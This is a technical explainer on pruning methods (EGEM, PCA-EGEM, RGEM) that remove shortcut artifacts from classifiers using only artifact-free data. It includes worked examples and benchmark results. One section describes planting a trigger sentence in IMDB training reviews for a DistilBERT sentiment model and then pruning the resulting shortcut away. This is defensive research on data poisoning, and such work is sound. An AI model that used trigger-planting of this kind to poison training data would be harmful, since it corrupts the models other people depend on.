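Since Σ is symmetric and commutes with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, the new score wᵀ**a** equals w_oldᵀ Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ **a**, so RGEM is equivalent to keeping the old weights and multiplying the activations by Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹. This matrix has the same eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) as Σ. Along an eigenvector where the mean squared activation is σ, it multiplies the activation by σ / (σ + λ), which is the PCA-EGEM coefficient without the centring.

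PCA-EGEM can be written in the same way, as **ā** + S(S + λI)⁻¹(**a** − **ā**), where S = Σ − **āā**ᵀ is the covariance matrix. The difference in centring disappears if RGEM can also change, without penalty, the constant that the last layer adds to the score. The best constant keeps the average output unchanged. Substituting it into the objective replaces **a** with **a** − **ā** throughout, and the solution is exactly PCA-EGEM.

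RGEM's matrix had also appeared in earlier work. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, used R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, the same matrix with R for Σ and α⁻² for λ, to make a network reproduce one of several patterns it had stored. The matrix damps the directions that the chosen pattern does not use. de Jong (2021), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors*, derived a neuron-by-neuron version whose factors have exactly the form of EGEM's. This version needs much less memory, since the factors for 5,000 neurons take 40 kilobytes and a full matrix takes 200 megabytes. It was as accurate as the full matrix but slightly less stable, and it worked well only after de Jong had randomly rescaled the neurons before training. The rescaling is especially useful when different patterns activate overlapping regions.

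PCA-EGEM differs from RGEM in practice mainly because it can act at many depths in the network, while RGEM can change only the last layer.

### What centring does to a neuron that is always on

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every approved photograph. Its mean squared activation is 25, so with λ = 0.1 EGEM gives it a coefficient of 25 / 25.1 = 0.996. If the tag raises this neuron to 9, EGEM keeps almost all of the increase, even though the neuron never varied on the approved photographs.

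PCA-EGEM instead fixes the neuron at 5 for every future input. The neuron's variance is zero, so its coefficient is zero, but step 4 restores its average of 5. Its contribution to the approved predictions stays the same, and the tag can no longer affect predictions through this neuron. But PCA-EGEM also blocks legitimate changes, such as a drop to 1 on a kind of animal missing from the approved data.

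As λ grows, EGEM pulls every activation towards zero, while PCA-EGEM, because it centres the activations, pulls them towards the average of the approved data. This is why the untagged car's score in the first table rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

### Directions can create a new shortcut

EGEM cannot make the output depend on a neuron that the network previously ignored. Linhardt and colleagues argue that PCA-EGEM, too, can only reduce the network's sensitivity. Its four steps never enlarge the overall size of a change in a layer's activations, but they can make the output more sensitive to an individual neuron, as the riding school's sandy arena shows.

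The horse neuron and the sand neuron both have an activation of 1 on every approved photograph of a horse and 0 on every approved photograph of a car. Their original weights are 3 and 0. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and all the variance, 0.5, lies along (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.833 for that direction and 0 for the direction that distinguishes horse from sand.

| Photograph | Horse, sand | Original score | EGEM | PCA-EGEM |
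|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in the arena | 1, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Horse in a meadow | 1, 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Empty arena | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Car elsewhere | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After PCA-EGEM, as after RGEM, the classifier mistakes an empty arena for a horse, which the original never did. The explanation the user approved also changes. On the arena photographs, Gradient × Input gave the horse neuron a score of 3 and the sand neuron 0 in the original network, but it gives each 1.25 in the refined network. PCA-EGEM preserves the contribution of each direction, and here one direction contains both horse and sand.

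The example is extreme because the two neurons always fire together on the approved data. Including a few images of horses in a meadow would weaken the effect, since they would add some variance in the direction that separates horse from sand. Still, while pruning directions can remove shortcuts that share neurons with valid features, it can also merge features that always appear together in the approved data.

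### Four cues on handwritten digits

Linhardt and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In their basic test, they added three pixels to a corner of 70 percent of the training images of the digit 8. For this comparison, they also tried blurring the digit, removing its lower part and shifting its colour, with each cue equally common. Their small network had two convolutional layers, with 8 and 16 channels, followed by a layer of 200 neurons and an output layer of ten.

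They refined each network with 50 approved images per digit and a slack of 5 percent, so they pruned as strongly as they could without losing more than 5 percent of validation accuracy. They averaged clean and poisoned accuracy over ten runs.

The added pixels and the missing lower part, the two cues that are each confined to one place in the image, hurt the original network's accuracy most. EGEM handled only the added pixels well and lowered accuracy for the other three cues. PCA-EGEM had high accuracy for all four.

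Scaling single neurons can hardly deal with a cue like a missing lower part. This cue presumably works partly by silencing neurons that respond to the lower strokes of a digit, and multiplying a silent neuron by any factor leaves it silent. PCA-EGEM can partly restore the missing activation from neurons that usually fire along with the silenced one. In the two-neuron example, the tag pushed the second neuron down to 0 and PCA-EGEM brought it back to 0.27.

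Linhardt and colleagues have a more general explanation. They suspect that the extra pixels affect only a few filters or neurons, so that the cue lines up with the units EGEM prunes, whereas the other cues change many neurons a little. To test this, they took 100 images of the digit 8, ran each through the network with and without the cue, and recorded the change in activations at every layer they refined. They measured how concentrated the change was with the ratio

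‖**a**_cue − **a**‖₂ / ‖**a**_cue − **a**‖₁.

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute changes. If only one of four neurons changes, say by 2, the ratio is 2 / 2 = 1. If all four change by 1, it is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If all n neurons in a layer change equally, the ratio is 1/√n, or about 0.07 for a layer of 200.

The added pixels had the highest ratio, which fits the explanation. The ratio is a common measure of sparsity, but it depends on the number of neurons. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that it fails their Cloning test, which requires a list's sparsity to stay the same when the list is joined to a copy of itself. The ratio instead falls by a factor of √2. It is therefore a fair way to compare four cues in the same layer, but a poor way to compare layers of different widths.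 Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, which passes all six of their tests.

EGEM's success also doesn't depend directly on how concentrated the change is. If the cue changes a single neuron that the approved digits use heavily, EGEM keeps the shortcut even though the ratio is 1. If the cue changes fifty neurons that are inactive on the approved digits, EGEM removes the shortcut completely even though the ratio is only 0.14. A more direct test would measure how much of the change falls on neurons that are barely active on the approved data or, for PCA-EGEM, in directions where those data barely vary.

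## How hard should one prune when the shortcut cannot be seen?

EGEM and PCA-EGEM both need a value for λ. If it is too small, the shortcut survives, and if it is too large, pruning damages features the classifier needs. The user can't find the best compromise by comparing clean and poisoned accuracy at several values, because measuring poisoned accuracy requires images with the artifact, which the user doesn't have. Pruning rarely raises clean accuracy, so tuning for the highest clean accuracy tends to select almost no pruning.

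Most research on shortcuts avoids this problem by tuning on examples of the shortcut. Researchers sort the validation images into groups, such as tagged horses, untagged horses, tagged cars and untagged cars, and choose the settings that give the best accuracy on the worst group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to pick the final version of every method it compares, including those designed to work without group labels.

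Some methods tune without group labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) infers groups from the data by looking for subsets where the cue and the label are related differently. That can't work on approved data, where the cue never appears. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), software edits each validation image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher, such as a human expert, judges whether the edit really changed the class. The share of edits the teacher accepts is the score for choosing a model. In Delzer and Bender's test of this technique, the image generator had trained on data containing the shortcut. A generator trained only on the riding school's photographs would probably never draw a copyright tag, so the teacher would have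 no such edit to reject.

### One setting for the whole network

Linhardt and colleagues prune many layers, and each layer could have its own λ. To avoid a search over all of them, they set a target for the average pruning coefficient in each layer and derive every target from a single number α between 0 and 1:

τ_l = 1 − (1 − α)(l − 1)/(L − 1).

Here L is the number of layers to prune and l is a layer's position among them. With L = 5 and α = 0.2, the fraction (l − 1)/(L − 1) rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so the targets are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first target is always 1, which requires no pruning, and the last is always α.

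The next step is to find a λ for each layer that brings the average coefficient down to the target or just below it. Every coefficient falls as λ rises, so an exponential search works. It starts with a small λ, doubles it until the average drops below the target, then narrows the interval between the last two values. Suppose the target is 0.4 for the earlier layer with body, rider and tag neurons, whose mean squared activations were 4, 1 and 0.0001. At λ = 0.1 the average coefficient is 0.63. Doubling λ repeatedly gives 0.60, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.37, so the right value lies between 0.8 and 1.6. It is about 1.27, which leaves the body neuron at 76 percent of its strength, the rider neuron at 44 percent and the tag neuron at almost nothing.

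Because the target is an average, its effect on one neuron depends on the rest of the layer. With a target of 0.8, the search could stop at λ = 0.00015. The body and rider neurons would keep nearly all their strength, but the tag neuron would keep 40 percent. A mild target can therefore leave a shortcut partly intact even when the approved data hardly activate it.

The schedule comes from work on shrinking networks. In *Fast On-the-fly Retraining-free Sparsification of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ashouri, Abdelrahman and Dos Remedios (2018) set small weights to zero, using a threshold that rises from the first layer to the last. They justified this "triangular" method by arguing that later layers usually have more weights to spare, and that cutting too much from early layers removes many of the paths that later layers depend on. Neither reason concerns where shortcuts are. The triangular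 method did best in their tests on networks whose layers grow steadily, but removing a set percentage of weights from each layer worked better on VGG and ResNet networks, the two families that Linhardt and colleagues use for photographs. Those tests measured compression, so they are only weak evidence about removing shortcuts.

### A budget of clean accuracy

To choose α, Linhardt and colleagues try 14 values, from 1, which requires no pruning anywhere, down to 0.00001. For a slack of s percent, they take the strongest pruning that leaves validation accuracy no more than s percent below the original network's.

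| α | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

With no slack the user picks α = 0.6, with 1 percent slack 0.4, and with 5 percent slack 0.2.

The original network scores 100 percent in this table because approved images are by definition ones it classifies correctly. If the validation images are approved too, slack is the share of approved predictions that the user will let pruning change.

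The rule assumes that pruning will remove the shortcut before it reaches features that the approved predictions need. Removing a shortcut that the approved images never trigger does not lower clean accuracy, so a user can keep pruning until accuracy starts to fall. If the shortcut shares neurons or directions with useful features, it may still be present at that point, and allowing some loss of accuracy lets pruning go further. Linhardt and colleagues also want this slack because, without it, the rule tends to select hardly any pruning.

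### What different amounts of slack did

Linhardt and colleagues could check the rule because they knew the artifacts. They used six tasks: the handwritten digits with extra pixels, skin lesions with coloured patches, and four pairs of classes from the photograph collection ImageNet. Three of the pairs were cartons and either crates, envelopes or packets, with a watermark and web address as the artifact. The fourth was mountain bikes and tandems, with a grey frame as the artifact. For each task they pruned with PCA-EGEM at various levels of slack and measured clean and poisoned accuracy, averaged over five runs.

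On most tasks, increasing the slack at first narrowed the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy, unless the gap was already as small as it would get. Beyond a certain amount of slack, the two accuracies fell together. Linhardt and colleagues think pruning first removes the shortcut and features the network doesn't use, then starts to remove features it needs.

The turning point differed between datasets. On the digits, 5 percent slack lowered both clean and poisoned accuracy by about four points, while zero slack would have removed the shortcut without any loss. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the small digit network learned only a few important features and that one of its layers kept the artifact almost separate from them. If so, the gentlest pruning is enough, and any more harms the network.

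Five percent was also too much for cartons against envelopes. The best slack differed among the three carton tasks, although all three share the same artifact and network. Linhardt and colleagues assume this is because the class paired with cartons loses its essential features at a different pruning strength in each task. If so, the right slack depends on the task as well as the artifact, and a user who found the right value for cartons and crates could not safely reuse it for cartons and envelopes.

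Linhardt and colleagues propose a rule of thumb of 1 to 5 percent based on these experiments, perhaps lower when the approved dataset is small. PCA-EGEM was the most robust of the methods they compared over much of the range, and its lead was larger below 5 percent.

However, they arrived at this range by looking at poisoned accuracy, which a user can't do, and they report their main results at 5 percent slack on the same six tasks. Those results may therefore be somewhat better than a user should expect on a new artifact. The bias is probably small, since a single value shared by six tasks is hard to overfit, and 5 percent was visibly wrong for two of them. But the six tasks contain only four different artifacts. The best evidence that the rule generalizes is a later experiment on film reviews. Linhardt and colleagues kept the slack at 5 percent for a different kind of network and a planted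 sentence as the artifact, and pruning removed most of the shortcut's effect. A stricter test would choose the slack on one set of artifacts and measure the result on another.

Finding a few images with the artifact might not solve the problem. Delzer and Bender tuned several correction methods with only two validation images in each rare group, such as blond men in a hair-colour task where most blond people were women. The validation scores were consistently higher than the corrected classifiers' actual performance, and sometimes led to the wrong settings. A classifier could get both images right by luck, or a sound one could fail on an unusual image.

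### How many approved images

Linhardt and colleagues repeated their main experiment with 25, 50, 200, 500 and 700 approved images per class, keeping the slack at 5 percent. Where a class had too few images, they reused some.

Small samples were often enough to raise poisoned accuracy considerably, but they tended to lower clean accuracy, because a few dozen images don't activate every feature the classifier needs and pruning removes some of those they miss. In the mountain-bike task, for example, 25 images per class leave PCA-EGEM with at most 49 of the 4,096 directions in the network's widest layers, even with a tiny λ. If the average coefficient counts all 4,096 directions, it cannot exceed 0.012, so these layers meet every target from 0.1 upwards at any λ. With so few images, the choice of sample determines much of the pruning that α is supposed to control.

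The user can at least measure this loss by checking clean accuracy on held-out images. With PCA-EGEM, the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy was fairly small across sample sizes, so clean accuracy after pruning was a reasonable guide to poisoned accuracy. It would be a poor guide where pruning leaves much of the shortcut in place, as happened with the skin lesion images.

The digits and cartons against envelopes were exceptions, with accuracy falling as the sample grew. The gap between clean and poisoned accuracy stayed almost constant, which suggests that these classifiers lost useful features with larger samples but did not become more vulnerable to the artifact. These are also the two tasks where 5 percent slack prunes too hard.

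Linhardt and colleagues attribute this to the effect of sample size on pruning strength. A small sample activates fewer neurons, so more neurons get a coefficient of zero and pruning is stronger. A larger sample weakens pruning, and it may also include images that resemble the artifact and so protect it. This explains why more images could leave more of a shortcut in place, but it doesn't fit the two exceptions well, because if pruning was already too strong there, weakening it should have helped.

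Another possible cause is that the same percentage of slack allows fewer mistakes in a small sample. If the user holds back a fifth of the images for validation, 25 images per class leave 10 validation images for cartons and envelopes. A single new mistake then lowers accuracy by 10 points, so 5 percent slack allows none. With 700 images per class, there are 280 validation images, and 5 percent slack allows 14 mistakes. On a task where the ideal slack is near zero, a small sample would therefore give roughly the right setting by accident. The effect should be weaker for the ten digits, where 25 images per class leave 50 for validation and 5 percent slack allows two mistakes.

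Linhardt and colleagues also varied the sample size for PCA-EGEM at 1 percent slack, the lower end of their range. Clean accuracy often levelled off with fewer images than at 5 percent, and poisoned accuracy changed little on average. But on the carton tasks, the weaker pruning left more of the shortcut in place. Poisoned accuracy fell most for cartons against packets, where the approved images may keep the artifact from being pruned. The right slack therefore differs even between tasks with the same artifact, since 5 percent prunes too much for envelopes and 1 percent too little for packets.

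### Which layers to prune

The user also has to choose which layers to prune without seeing the shortcut. A network may represent a coloured patch most distinctly in an early layer and a more complex cue in a later one. Someone who knew the cue could focus the pruning on the layer that represents it most distinctly. Linhardt and colleagues assume no such knowledge and prune after every block, and after every ReLU that follows a layer outside the blocks. In the film-review classifier, they prune the output of each attention block, the part of the network that combines information from different words.

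To find where the artifacts showed up, they took ten training images from a task, added the artifact to copies of them, and compared the two sets at each layer. The score was one minus the ratio of the average distance within each set to the average distance across all twenty images, so a higher score means the artifact separates the sets more cleanly. The separation was clearest just before the last layer for the digits, and in layers close to the input, which the schedule prunes least, for the skin lesions and the mountain bikes.

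The schedule may still be right for those two tasks. An artifact that is easy to detect in early layers can still be removable in later ones. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so pruning the early layers harder could do more harm than good. Accuracy on clean data would show the damage from harder pruning but not whether it removed the artifact.

Even people who know the cue find it hard to guess the best layer at which to block it. Delzer and Bender tested the method by Anders and colleagues, which blocks a known cue at one chosen layer. When the cue was background brightness, blocking it right after the first convolutional layer worked best, as they had expected. When the cue was gender and the task was to recognise blond hair, the best position was the fourth in one version of the dataset and the sixth in another, although the versions differed only in their group proportions.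 Blocking at the first position helped slightly in one version and was the worst choice in the other. In the version where the sixth position was best, choosing by validation score would have selected the first.

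## How much does it help on benchmarks with known artifacts?

Linhardt and colleagues tested EGEM and PCA-EGEM on the same six image tasks they used to study slack. For each task, they took a classifier trained on data containing an artifact, refined it using only artifact-free images at 5 percent slack, and measured its accuracy on clean and poisoned data, averaged over five runs. They also ran a smaller test on film reviews.

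### The six tasks

| Task | Artifact | Share of the affected class's training images that have it | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), ten classes | Three-pixel mark on 8s | 70% | 10,000 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019), eight classes | Coloured patch on melanocytic nevi | 1.5% | 2,534 |
| Carton or crate (ImageNet) | Watermark and web address on cartons | 43.8% | 100 |
| Carton or envelope (ImageNet) | The same | 43.8% | 100 |
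| Carton or packet (ImageNet) | The same | 43.8% | 100 |
| Mountain bike or tandem (ImageNet) | Grey frame on mountain bikes | 2.8% | 100 |

The researchers planted only the mark on the digits. The other artifacts were already in the public datasets. Medical staff most likely added the coloured patches while examining patients, according to BIFOLD's *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*. A classifier that associates these patches with melanocytic nevi, which are common and usually harmless moles, could mistake a malignant lesion for a mole because the photograph contains a patch.

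Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, had found the artifacts in the ImageNet photographs. They grouped the heatmaps of each class by similarity, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done for the horse classifier, and inspected the groups that stood apart. One group of mountain bike pictures had a grey border. Some carton pictures had Chinese characters across the middle and a mark in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin mark also occurs in many other classes, and adding it to test images reduced their network's performance only slightly. Linhardt and colleagues paste both marks onto their test images, but the Chinese characters probably cause most of the drop in performance.

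ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class. By that estimate, about 530 carton images have the marks and only about 35 mountain bike images have the frame.

For the digits, Linhardt and colleagues trained a small network from scratch. For the skin lesions, they fine-tuned a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. For the photographs, they downloaded pretrained networks, ResNet50 for the cartons and VGG-16 for the mountain bikes, and used them without further training. The photograph tasks therefore most closely match the situation of a user with a third-party model.

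The downloaded networks distinguish 1,000 classes, but each task compares only two. Linhardt and colleagues paired each affected class with the classes whose scores were most similar to its own, since a natural artifact is unlikely to cause confusion between classes that have little in common. For example, a watermark may lead a network to mistake a crate for a carton, but would rarely lead it to mistake a dog for one. The tasks therefore test the artifacts where they can do the most harm.

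### Approved images and test images

The approved data were 700 correctly classified, artifact-free images per class. Linhardt and colleagues used four-fifths of them for refinement and the rest to choose the refinement strength.

All of these images came from the classifiers' own training data, so the tests are easier than the situation the method is meant for. The riding school's photographs would come from a different camera and place. Pruning based on them might remove features the classifier needs elsewhere, and these tests cannot measure that loss because the approved images and the test images come from the same collection.

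In the carton tasks, the variation between runs also understates how much the result depends on the sample, because all five runs must have used almost the same carton images. Without the marked images, only about 700 of the 1,200 cartons remain, and the network misclassifies some of those.

The digits are a partial exception. Linhardt and colleagues wanted approved images that differed systematically from the rest, as a user's images would. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. Then they picked one of those numbers and a threshold by hand, so that every marked 8 fell on the same side. They drew the approved images from the other side, which had 39,942 unmarked images covering all ten digits.

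The artifact still helps on the class that had it in training, so the poisoned test is not the worst case, as the horse example showed.

### Ridge and Retrain

Linhardt and colleagues compared their methods with the unchanged network, RGEM, and two corrections that learn from the labels of the approved images.

Ridge throws away the weights of the last layer and fits new ones by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. If y is the correct label, written as a number, and **a** is the list of activations entering the last layer, the new weights are

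w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ E[y**a**],

where Σ is the matrix of average products of activations, as in RGEM. RGEM uses the old network's output in place of y. Researchers also know this approach as deep feature reweighting (DFR), which works well when they can tune it on images with and without the artifact. Here there are no images with the artifact.

Ridge can still remove a shortcut. If the tag neuron's activation is zero on every approved image, any λ above zero sets its weight to zero. To see this, multiply both sides of the ridge solution by (Σ + λI), which gives (Σ + λI)w = E[y**a**]. The tag neuron's row of Σ and its entry in E[y**a**] are both zero, so the equation for its weight is λ × w_tag = 0.

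Retrain continues ordinary training on the approved images and adjusts every layer. It is the most flexible method and requires the most computation. As with the backdoors in *Fine-Pruning*, it barely changes neurons that are inactive on the approved images, so it can weaken a shortcut only where the shortcut shares neurons with features in those images.

Under the same slack rule, Ridge and RGEM use the largest λ that keeps validation accuracy within 5 percent of the original, and Retrain uses the largest number of passes through the data, up to 100, that stays within the same limit.

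### Handwritten digits

The original network lost about 30 percent of its clean accuracy when the mark was added to every digit. The mark did not fully determine its predictions, since a network that called every marked digit an 8 would be right only about a tenth of the time.

With every correction method, clean and poisoned accuracy both ended up within 4 percent of the original network's clean accuracy. EGEM and PCA-EGEM lost slightly more clean accuracy than the others, but they had virtually no gap between clean and poisoned accuracy.

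The methods performed similarly on this task with 700 approved images per class. With fewer images, Retrain fell behind, needing more than 200 per class to reach 90 percent poisoned accuracy, while all the other methods did so with 25.

### Skin lesions

No method removed the shortcut completely from the skin-lesion classifier. EGEM and PCA-EGEM had the highest poisoned accuracy and the smallest gaps between clean and poisoned accuracy. Only PCA-EGEM raised poisoned accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and it kept its clean accuracy.

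Retrain was the only method that raised clean accuracy, but its poisoned accuracy was practically the same as the original network's. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that leaving a feature out of a limited set of training images is not enough to remove it from a network. This agrees with the argument about silent neurons, but the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may also have contributed. They used a rate of 0.0000001 for Retrain on this task, a thousandth of the 0.0001 they had used to train the original skin-lesion network. On the digits, where Retrain removed most of the shortcut, the two rates were the same. A higher rate on the skin lesions might have changed the result in either direction, so the task is weaker evidence against retraining than it first appears.

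There is also some doubt about what the network was predicting. The main text describes eight diagnoses, but the supplement says that the researchers kept only the network's first two outputs for this task, and its list of layers for the skin network ends in two outputs. That list may be mislabeled, because the supplement's text assigns it to a network for portrait photographs, which does have two classes. A labeling mistake would not explain the remark about keeping two outputs.

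A gain of 10 points means something different with two classes than with eight, because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy with two equally common classes and 12.5 percent with eight. The amount of approved data would also differ, with up to 1,400 images for two classes and up to 5,600 for eight.

Some of the accuracy loss in this task may be unrelated to the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues cut one patch out of a photograph and pasted it onto the test images, where it may have covered part of a lesion. That could lower the accuracy of even a network without the shortcut, and pruning should not be expected to recover this loss.

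### Cartons and mountain bikes

PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on the carton tasks except for cartons against envelopes, where Retrain had the highest accuracy on both clean and poisoned images. Linhardt and colleagues attribute PCA-EGEM's lower accuracy on poisoned images in that task to a slack that was too generous, rather than to pruning itself.

No method had a higher poisoned accuracy than the original network when the task was to tell mountain bikes from tandems. The frame had little effect on the original network, and Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the clean accuracy lost through refinement outweighed the gain in robustness.

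The frame may have had little effect because mountain bikes and tandems are easier to tell apart than cartons and their rivals, so an artifact needs a stronger influence to change the network's answer. Rarity alone doesn't explain the small effect, since only 1.5 percent of the moles had a patch, compared with 2.8 percent of mountain bikes with a frame, yet the patches did much more harm. Linhardt and colleagues measured similarity by the average difference between the probabilities that a network assigned to two classes. The difference was about 0.69 for cartons and each of their three rivals and 0.83 for mountain bikes and tandems. They measured these differences with ResNet50 but tested the mountain bikes on VGG-16, so the figures are only a rough guide.

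They also added the frame more carefully than the other artifacts, shrinking each photograph to fit inside so that the frame did not hide the edges of the picture. That makes the test cleaner, but it also makes the bicycle smaller.

The test sets for all four ImageNet tasks are small, with only 50 labelled photographs per class. Linhardt and colleagues doubled them by adding mirror images, but a mirror image usually gets the same answer as the original, so this adds little information. With 100 independent photographs and an accuracy of 90 percent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Testing two methods on the same photographs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of two or three points on one task could still be chance. Averaging over five runs does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run used the same test photographs.

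The clean accuracy on the carton tasks may also be too high. Linhardt and colleagues define it as accuracy on images without the artifact, and they report removing the one framed mountain bike from the test set, but they do not mention removing marked cartons. If marks are as common on the test cartons as on the training cartons, about 22 of the 50 test cartons would have them. The shortcut would then help the original network on supposedly clean images, and part of the apparent drop in clean accuracy after refinement would come from losing that help.

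Bender and colleagues later compared several corrections on five image datasets. They cite the method among the corrections based on explanations but did not test it, so their results do not settle how it ranks.

### Why changing only the last layer can fall short

RGEM and Ridge lagged on some of the tasks, and Linhardt and colleagues suspect this is because these methods can change only the last layer. As a hypothetical example, suppose an early layer of the skin-lesion network has one neuron for the texture of a mole and another for a coloured patch, and a neuron just before the last layer adds the two activations together.

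| Photograph | Texture | Patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole, no patch | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Melanoma with patch | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Melanoma, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last layer receives the same number for the mole and the melanoma with a patch, so no choice of weights in that layer can separate them. RGEM and Ridge have to keep the neuron because the approved moles depend on it. EGEM can prune the early layer instead. The patch neuron does not activate on the approved images, so its coefficient is close to zero, and the sum for the melanoma with a patch falls to about 0.

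Linhardt and colleagues cite their layer scores as evidence that real networks can resemble this example. Each score measures how well a layer separates images with the artifact from images without it. The scores use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two activation vectors but not on their magnitudes. If the average distance is 0.2 within each set and 0.4 between the sets, it is 0.3 overall and the score is 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 0.33.

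RGEM and Ridge did well on the digits task, where the separation was clearest just before the last layer, so the scores fit the explanation.

Anders and colleagues reached a similar result for the frame with a different method. They grouped the mountain-bike images by their attributions at each layer of a VGG-16 network, and the groups were most distinct at the input. A more complex cue, the bare upper bodies in photographs of swimming trunks, contributed to groups that were most distinct at an intermediate layer. They suggest that more complex artifacts stand out most at deeper layers. They also warn that a well-separated group is not necessarily a shortcut.

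However, separation is only indirect evidence about which method will work. The score compares the effect of the artifact with the ordinary differences between images, so a low score in the last layer could mean that the artifact has merged with useful features, or only that other differences are larger there. Clear separation in early layers does not guarantee success. In the mountain-bike task, EGEM and PCA-EGEM, which can prune those layers, did not improve on the original network either.

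A last-layer correction can perform poorly even when it has examples of the artifact. Bender and colleagues tested one such method, DFR, on portraits in which a copyright tag was closely correlated with smiling, and gave it labels showing which images had the tag. Average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and tag rose only from 51.3 to 53.0 percent. They argue that such methods perform poorly when the rare combinations contain few images, so where the network represents the tag is only one possible cause of the small gain.

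### A stock sentence in film reviews

The film-review experiment comes closest to a clear demonstration, given the failure on the sixth task and the doubts about the ImageNet test sets. Linhardt and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compact language model that others had already trained to classify text as positive or negative. They trained it further on IMDB film reviews, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive training reviews. The sentence is plausible in a review but has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film.

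They then refined the network with PCA-EGEM, using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative validation reviews, none of which contained the planted sentence.

| | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| After PCA-EGEM | 90.1% | 88.8% |

A classifier that gives every review the same answer gets 50 percent accuracy. The sentence had lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, and refinement recovered 38.8 of them. The gap between clean and poisoned accuracy shrank to 1.3 points. Refinement also lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points, which means about 30 percent more mistakes on ordinary reviews.

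Whether refinement improves overall accuracy depends on how often the sentence occurs after deployment. If a share p of reviews contain it, spread evenly over positive and negative ones, the original network's expected accuracy is 92.4 − 42.4p and the refined network's is 90.1 − 1.3p. These are equal at p = 2.3/41.1 ≈ 0.056, so refinement helps if more than about 6 percent of reviews contain the sentence. The original network is more accurate if the sentence is rarer or occurs only in positive reviews, as it did in training.

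To see which words the network relied on, Linhardt and colleagues also replaced each token (a word or part of a word) with a placeholder for an unknown one and measured how much the output changed. DistilBERT splits "unrefined" into four tokens, one of which is "fine", and the original network relied mainly on that token. The refined network relied on it much less. When they repeated the experiment with the sentence "But that's just my opinion.", the network did not learn the shortcut, although the sentence was just as good a clue to the label.

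The shortcut therefore seems to have grown out of the language model's existing association of "fine" with praise. That makes the success of pruning more surprising, because ordinary reviews also use the word, which should keep pruning from removing the neurons that respond to it. Pruning may work because the network represents "fine" differently inside the stock sentence, in directions that ordinary reviews hardly activate.

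This experiment is some evidence that the method works beyond images and beyond the networks the researchers developed it on. They drew the approved reviews from data not used to train the classifier, which is closer to a user's situation than the image tasks are. But they tested only one planted sentence and report no results for Ridge, Retrain or RGEM on the reviews, so it is unclear whether a simpler correction would have done as well.

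## What does the pruned model lose?

Refinement lowered clean accuracy by a few points on some benchmarks. Clean accuracy is measured only on images similar to the approved ones, so it can miss the loss of valid features that those images don't contain. Any rule that uses only the network and the approved data risks pruning such features, because neither shows whether an unseen feature is valid.

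### Two deployments with the same approved data

Suppose the horse classifier has one neuron for a horse's shape and another for quilted cloth. The horse score is

score = 1 × (shape activation) + 1.5 × (cloth activation),

and the classifier answers "horse" above 1 and "car" otherwise. The riding school took its approved photographs in summer, and none of them shows any cloth. Two other organisations might use the refined classifier:

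- a stable yard in winter, where some horses wear rugs that hide the whole body
- a storage firm, where some cars stand under quilted covers

A covered horse and a covered car both have a shape activation of 0 and a cloth activation of 2, so the original classifier gives both a score of 3 and calls both a horse. EGEM gives the cloth neuron a coefficient of 0, so the refined classifier calls both a car. If a fifth of the photographs in each place show cloth and the classifier gets the rest right, the accuracies are as follows.

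| Deployment | Original | After EGEM |
|---|---|---|
| Stable yard | 100% | 80% |
| Storage firm | 80% | 100% |

The network and the approved photographs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must produce the same refined network for both. That network's answer for a shape activation of 0 and a cloth activation of 2 is therefore wrong in one of the two places. Better attributions or a cleverer pruning rule would not fix this.

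Whether pruning helps therefore depends on what the unseen features are. Let p be the probability that an unseen feature is spurious, s the share of deployment images on which it would cause errors if it is spurious, and v the share on which the classifier needs it if it is valid. In expectation, pruning the feature prevents errors on a share ps of images and causes them on a share (1 − p)v, so it reduces errors overall when ps > (1 − p)v. If s and v are both 5 percent and p is 0.7, pruning prevents errors on 3.5 percent of images and causes them on 1.5 percent.

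Both s and v are small if the approved images are a random sample of the images the classifier will be used on. A feature that occurs in 1 percent of those images has a probability of 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 percent, of being absent from a random sample of 400. Pruning can therefore help or harm a lot mainly when the approved images differ from the deployment images, which is also when the user knows least about the deployment.

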